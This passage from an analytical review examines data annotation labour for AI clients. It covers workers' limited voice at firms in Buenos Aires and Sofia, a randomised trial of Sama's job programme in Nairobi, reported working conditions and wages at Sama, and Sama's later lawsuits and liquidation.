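Most of the platforms largely prevented workers from questioning the work. Workers generally had no way to send clients feedback, although one of the three platforms invited comments on some tasks. At the Buenos Aires company, Miceli and Posada write, concerns passed through managers and "hardly ever reach requesters" (clients). This seems to contradict Elisabeth, who described questions going all the way up to the client. But a question about how to apply a label has to go up until someone answers it, or the team can't finish the job, while an objection to the label itself can stop at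 the first manager who finds it inconvenient. Neither paper reports how many questions or objections reached clients.

Some workers didn't want more freedom. Several interviewees at both companies said that clear instructions and a small set of labels made the work easier, which isn't surprising given the tight deadlines. Miceli and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy guided workers as well as constraining them.

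### The satellite images

Annotators often knew too little to object. Ali managed the project on damaged cars without knowing what the pictures were for. When the researcher asked about it, he said, "I don't ask about this". Miceli and colleagues found that such ignorance was very common among annotators in Sofia and somewhat less common in Buenos Aires.

In *‘I hope this isn’t for weapons’*, Miceli (2024) described Fatma, an annotator in Sofia who did wonder what her work was for. Fatma had fled Aleppo at 17, and the company had recruited her at a refugee camp. When Miceli met her in 2019, she was 21 and was marking satellite images, separating trees from bushes and cars from people, roads and buildings. Miceli asked whether the pictures could be of Syria. Fatma said the architecture and vehicles looked familiar, though neither woman could be certain, and then whispered the sentence that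 became the article's title.

Fatma's manager said that the company had a firm policy against work on warfare technology, and that the client made autopilots for air transport. The client's website confirmed this but also listed drones, including for surveillance, among the uses of its technology. Military use was therefore possible, but Miceli found no proof of it. In *How We Made Data Workers' Inquiry*, she later goes further than the 2024 article supports, writing that Syrian refugees in Bulgaria labelled images for drones and "trained machines" that now patrol the skies over their hometowns.

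The uncertainty is itself a problem, though, because Fatma never got the chance to decide whether to do the work. She had obvious reasons to care where her labels went, and she might have refused if she had known that they would help to build a weapon. The client's secrecy is enough to explain why she went on labelling, without appealing to symbolic power or fear of dismissal.

### Telling workers what the data is for

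Miceli and Posada argue that clients would benefit from more openness. Annotators in Buenos Aires lend this some support, as they said they would do better work if they knew more about the clients and their products. Annotators can also spot gaps in the instructions. One platform client's instructions for labelling street scenes left out people lying on benches or on the ground, and the client had to issue a correction. Withdrawing and rewriting a task costs money, and a model that the public considers discriminatory can ruin a product.

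Miceli's other remedy is for clients and annotation companies to document their decisions together. In the 2020 and 2021 papers, she and her colleagues argue that records help companies prove what a client ordered if it later complains, preserve know-how when staff leave, pass audits, and comply with laws such as the EU's data protection rules. The 2021 paper also reports why few companies do this. Anna had never heard of a client who asked for more transparency. Nati said that when a client buys eighty hours of work and the team spends twenty of them on documentation, the job stops being profitable.

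Between 2019 and 2021, Miceli and her colleagues persuaded both companies to try some of this. The Sofia company started a machine learning course for its workers that included ethics. The Buenos Aires company asked Nati to redesign its records, and she built a wiki that was supposed to teach workers about the projects. But team leaders were soon writing it for clients, who kept adding requirements, and one team leader, Sole, asked, "who am I doing this for?" Managers restricted access because clients wanted confidentiality, and some workers didn't realise they could look up other projects.

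In late 2021 the researchers held online workshops to find out what the workers wanted. The Buenos Aires company sent 13 data workers and four managers. It repeatedly declined to invite a client, and it turned down a session without managers, citing scheduling problems. The Sofia company, which by then passed most of its projects to a partner organisation in Syria, was more accommodating. Three of its clients, researchers at a Nordic university, joined 13 Syrian workers. When the clients tried to imagine what annotators needed to know, they thought of label types, difficult cases and precision. The workers also wanted to know how much they would earn, and whether the data might harm the people in it or the annotators who had to look at it. They suggested that clients should promise in writing not to use sensitive data for harmful purposes. After the managers and clients left, the workers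 talked mainly about pay.

The Buenos Aires workers had somewhat different priorities. They asked for more detail about what each client expected, because the company used individual metrics in its periodic evaluations. More detail would have made their jobs easier, but it would also have helped them match the client's view more closely, which is the habit Miceli criticises. Miceli and colleagues don't report that any client changed a label because of the project. Miceli later wrote that workers' conditions "didn't change because of my research".

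Her case to clients works best where clients and annotators want the same thing. No maker of self-driving cars wants its cars to miss a man asleep on the pavement, so it should be glad if an annotator points him out. A company that sells surveillance drones has much less to gain from telling Syrian refugees what their labels are for, and it might lose some annotators by doing so. The written promise that the Syrian workers proposed would be more useful there, since they would learn something even if the company refused to sign. Few clients are likely to offer one unprompted. Some people in the industry told Miceli and colleagues that laws would be an excellent incentive for companies to keep proper records, and laws would probably also encourage companies to tell workers what those records contain.

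## What do other studies of impact sourcing firms show?

MIT researchers found in the randomised trial at Sama that a chance of a job there raised young people's earnings considerably. Later interviews at the same firm describe insecure contracts, unpaid overtime and sexual coercion, which the trial wasn't designed to detect.

### The trial in Nairobi

Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft (2021), in *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya*, followed 1,115 applicants to Sama's free ten-day training course. The applicants were between 18 and 35, had finished high school and spoke English, and about 60% had no job. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. A comparison group of 281 got neither the course nor a referral and had to wait a year or two before applying again. Another 286 took the course but couldn't apply for jobs at Sama. The other 548 took the course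 and got a referral to Sama, where they still had to pass interviews. This group was larger because Sama won a big contract and for three months insisted that all trainees be eligible for its jobs.

After about two and a half years, the referral group earned 4,973 Kenyan shillings a month more than the comparison group's average of 13,440, a gain of 37% (95% confidence interval about 15% to 59%). Unemployment was 10 percentage points lower than the comparison group's 30% (interval roughly 4 to 17 points). Most of the earnings gain came from more work, as the referral group worked 22% more hours and its average hourly earnings were only about 12% higher.

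These averages include everyone with a referral, although only half of them ever worked at Sama. If the course and the referral had no effect on the rest, those Sama hired gained about twice as much, or roughly 10,000 shillings a month. The gain was 60% for women and 26% for men. Part of this difference arises because women in the comparison group earned much less than men, so the same gain in shillings is a larger percentage for them.

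J-PAL, a research centre that promotes such trials, also reports in its summary, *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, that the referral group had 59% more savings. Atkin and colleagues also found that the group's members placed themselves half a rung higher on a ten-rung ladder of life satisfaction.

Training without a referral achieved little. After 16 months, people who were trained but not referred were doing worse than the comparison group on a measure of earnings that gives extra weight to people who earn nothing. By the last survey, their average earnings were 15% higher than the comparison group's, but the range of uncertainty runs from about 10% lower to 41% higher. Atkin and colleagues suspect that the course made people hold out for technical jobs they had no way of getting. The trainees had also heard that they could apply to Sama after about a year,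 but they never got the chance because the trial ran longer than planned. The researchers doubt that this explains the poor result at 16 months, since people they surveyed later were doing even worse.

The trial also has some evidence on Miceli and Posada's claim that these jobs don't lead to better ones. By the last survey, about 13% of the referral group had worked at Sama and left. They earned roughly 8,200 shillings a month more than the comparison group, while current employees earned about 9,700 more. But the leavers were about as likely as the comparison group to be unemployed, so their average includes both high earners and people with no work. There were only about 60 leavers, and neither Sama's hiring nor their leaving was randomized, so the most capable may have moved on to jobs they would have found anyway.

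The results look fairly solid otherwise. In the first follow-up, the referral group's response rate was 29 percentage points below the comparison group's, largely because people were at work when the interviewers rang. By the last survey, both rates were around 85%. About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya's Covid restrictions began in March 2020, when Sama's staff could work from home while others lost income, but the gain in earnings is about the same when those interviews are excluded. Sama was a partner in the study, along with the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action. J-PAL doesn't name a funder.

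Atkin and colleagues did not measure supervision, harassment or psychological harm. The jobs they describe involved tagging and annotating images, not moderating violent posts. Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, reported on post-traumatic stress and depression among moderators in Nairobi. One of them, whom she calls Wabe, had taught science to university students before he joined Sama. We can't learn much from the trial about people like him, because he had a different job and a very different background.

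### Inside three Sama offices

For *The poverty of ethical AI*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) studied working conditions by visiting two Sama offices in Nairobi and one in Gulu, in northern Uganda, in April and May 2023. Sama's senior managers had invited them and arranged most of the interviews. The researchers also independently found current and former workers, whose names they kept from the company.

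Managers said that most employees were probably on yearly contracts, but most workers said that theirs lasted one or three months, and some had contracts for a single week. Between projects, Sama put people "on the bench", where they waited without pay, sometimes for months. Managers estimated that about 1,000 people were on the bench at any time and that 2,000 more had completed the training course, so anyone who complained was easy to replace.

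The working day ran from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with an hour of breaks that had to include trips to the toilet. Software recorded whether each person was working, idle or looking at another website. Team leaders sometimes expected people who had missed their targets to stay an extra hour unpaid, or to work five or six unpaid hours on a Saturday. One worker said that when people complained of fatigue, managers reminded them that they would lose their jobs if the client pulled out.

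Miceli and Posada's best evidence of fear among workers came from platforms. Muldoon and colleagues also found plenty of fear at an impact sourcing firm, where workers had an employer and an office, but these workers were afraid of missing their targets. The researchers don't report whether anyone kept quiet about a label that seemed wrong, so the study supports Miceli's account of workers' dependence better than her account of how that dependence affects the data.

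Several interviewees also said that male managers demanded sex in exchange for jobs. One worker knew of five to seven cases in which managers had benched pregnant women shortly before they were due, to avoid paying for their leave. Interviews can't establish how common these abuses were, though some workers called the sexual demands widespread. Women gained the most in the trial, but some of the same women could also have been mistreated. A manager has more power over a worker when he can take away a well-paid job and she has no other.

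The fieldwork also casts some doubt on whether Sama was hiring the people the founders of impact sourcing had in mind. Of the 46 interviewees in the researchers' table, 30 had a bachelor's or master's degree. That number includes managers, but nearly everyone interviewed at the Gulu office was a graduate, and a supervisor said that only graduates now got entry-level jobs. Graduates can be poor too, and Sama reported that 70% of its impact sourcing recruits in Nairobi had lived on less than $1.90 a day.

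### Were Sama's wages low?

Atkin and colleagues call Sama's pay "generous", at about 2.5 times Kenya's minimum wage, while Muldoon and colleagues call it low. The two groups measured different things, a few years apart.

| What the figure counts | Period | Kenyan shillings a month |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings in the trial's comparison group, including people without work | about 2019–20 | 13,440 |
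| Average earnings of trial participants then working at Sama (calculated from Atkin and colleagues' results) | about 2019–20 | about 23,100 |
| Average pay at Sama including benefits, $301 | 2020 | about 32,000 |
| Sama's own estimate of a living wage in Kenya | 2022 | 27,469 |
| Base pay on one junior employee's payslip | 2023 | 23,805 |
| Starting pay, as another employee reported it | 2023 | 20,000 |

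The "2.5 times" figure is based on the $301, which includes benefits. J-PAL's summary applies it to salaries and then lists healthcare, pensions and meals as extras, which seems to count those benefits twice. Sama employees in the trial reported earnings of a little under twice the minimum wage.

They are also close to the 2023 payslip. If that payslip was typical, pay in shillings hardly changed in three years, while living costs rose a good deal. Sama raised its estimate of a living wage by 14.3% in 2022 alone.

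Sama advertised that it paid a living wage, which is a higher standard than the minimum wage because it is supposed to cover a decent life for a worker's family. A senior manager told the researchers that everyone reached the benchmark once benefits and average bonuses were counted. On base pay alone, some employees in Kenya fell short, and so did all the lowest-paid Ugandans who gave a figure. One employee in Kenya earned 28,000 shillings, just above the benchmark.

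Sama's staff probably earned much more than they would have elsewhere, but some earned less than Sama said they needed. Managers said its wages were 10–15% higher than those of other BPO companies in the region. Muldoon and colleagues give more weight to Sama's broken promise than to how its pay compared with other employers', which seems right because Sama had set the standard itself.

### Did clients leave Sama any choice?

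Muldoon and colleagues blame competition for much of this. Clients can move a contract to another continent over small differences in price, so a firm that offers longer contracts and higher wages risks losing work. Many managers imposed strict targets because they believed clients would insist on them. The study includes no client interviews or contract prices, so it can't show how much of the pressure actually came from clients. Clients had also asked for some of the better conditions the researchers saw.

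Sama's response to the findings complicates the explanation. The researchers belong to Fairwork, a project that scores companies out of ten and gives points only when it has evidence that they meet its standards. Sama's score rose from zero in August 2023 to five that December, after it raised base pay to the living wage, made 12 months the standard contract length, ended screen monitoring and set up systems to prevent unpaid overtime. Fairwork checked the changes with some of the workers it had interviewed.

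A company with no freedom to improve conditions could hardly have done all this in four months. Muldoon and colleagues suggest that Sama had unusually patient investors, including a development fund and a pension fund, and they acknowledge that bad publicity can push firms to improve conditions. They don't report what the improvements cost or whether any client paid more for them.

### Beyond Sama

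Sama can't represent the whole industry. Workers who had been at other BPO companies told Muldoon and colleagues that it was among the better employers, but the team didn't study those companies systematically. In *Making Data Work Count* (2024), Srravya Chandhiramowuli and colleagues report on fieldwork at two annotation centres in India, where managers counted nearly everything, from labels and errors to working time. They argue that this counting strengthens clients' authority over the work and leaves annotators little room for judgement. The practice closely resembles the scoreboard in Buenos Aires, and it suggests that close control is common in outsourced annotation, whatever a firm's social mission. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (2026), SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinationals, likewise blames large clients for precarious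 conditions well beyond Kenya.

Miceli has tried to widen the evidence through the Data Workers' Inquiry, in which workers investigate their own workplaces. Fifteen workers took part at its launch in 2024 and presented their findings in essays, films and other formats. Fasica Gebrekidan, who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama, wrote about trauma and drug dependency among her colleagues. Former colleagues may tell her things they would not tell a researcher in a meeting room the company had booked.

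But people who volunteer for such a project are likely to have complaints, and some participants were already campaigning for better conditions. Their accounts are good evidence that certain things happen at BPO companies, but they don't reliably show how often. Muldoon and colleagues had partly the opposite problem, because Sama picked many of their interviewees, but the researchers still heard serious complaints.

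Development organisations tend to start from unemployment instead. In *Working Without Borders* (2023), the World Bank estimated that between 154 million and 435 million people do gig work online, and argued that it can bring income to young people and women with few local options. The Bank also warned that most online gig workers lack social protection. The Sama trial supports the claim about income only indirectly, because it tested office jobs with an employer, not gigs on a platform. Miceli's objection to judging wages by local alternatives applies to both kinds of work.

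In *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, Gathimba (2026) argues that Kenya's government is so eager for outsourcing work that it has effectively sided with Meta. Her article is about a separate case, in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute accuse Meta of amplifying hatred during the Tigray war.

### Sama's replies and its liquidation

Sama disputed much of the criticism. Two days after TIME's investigation in February 2022, it published a reply, "What TIME got wrong", which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists in its file on the case. Later that year Daniel Motaung, a moderator Sama had dismissed in 2019, sued Sama and Meta, alleging human trafficking and poor mental health support. Sama called his allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to the Centre's *Former employee sues Meta & its contractor Sama for alleged human trafficking*.

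Context's *Meta's main content moderation partner exits in E. Africa* reported that Sama stopped content moderation in early 2023 and cut about 200 jobs, but kept labelling data for Meta. HapaKenya (2026) described a report that annotators doing this work in Nairobi had to review footage from people's wearable devices, including bathroom visits, bank cards and pornography. Labelling can evidently expose workers to distressing material too, so moderation and annotation are less distinct than Sama's change of business implied.

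Meta then ended the contract. On 16 April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama's country head said it was standard in the industry that "client programs evolve". HapaKenya suggested that Meta might be distancing itself from the place where workers had seen the footage. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that Sama planned to continue annotation and model evaluation.

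On 9 November, Perrigo's *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026) reported that Sama was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits in a letter to creditors, but losing a contract that had supported over a thousand jobs probably contributed. Some of the jobs whose benefits Atkin and colleagues measured probably also depended on a few large clients. ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* describes the whole Kenyan sector as relying on a few American technology companies.

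The lawsuits have continued since Sama stopped moderating content. Besides Motaung's case, 187 former moderators (185 in some reports) say they lost their jobs unfairly when that work ended. They also allege that Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta argued that it wasn't their employer and that Kenyan courts had no authority over a foreign company. The labour court rejected the second argument in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024 that the moderators could sue. Permission to sue doesn't decide whether Meta is liable, though TechCabal's *Meta's ex-content moderators seek $1.6 billion in compensation in Kenya* took it to mean that Meta can be held liable.

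A notice in *Latest Sama News & Updates*, from the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, reports that the labour court has since ruled for the 187, but the notice gives no date or sum. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that thirty other former moderators are suing Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called in November 2026 for compensation for data workers and tighter regulation of BPO companies. Workers who win damages from Sama may now have to wait alongside its other creditors, so their chances of being paid could depend on whether the courts hold Meta responsible.
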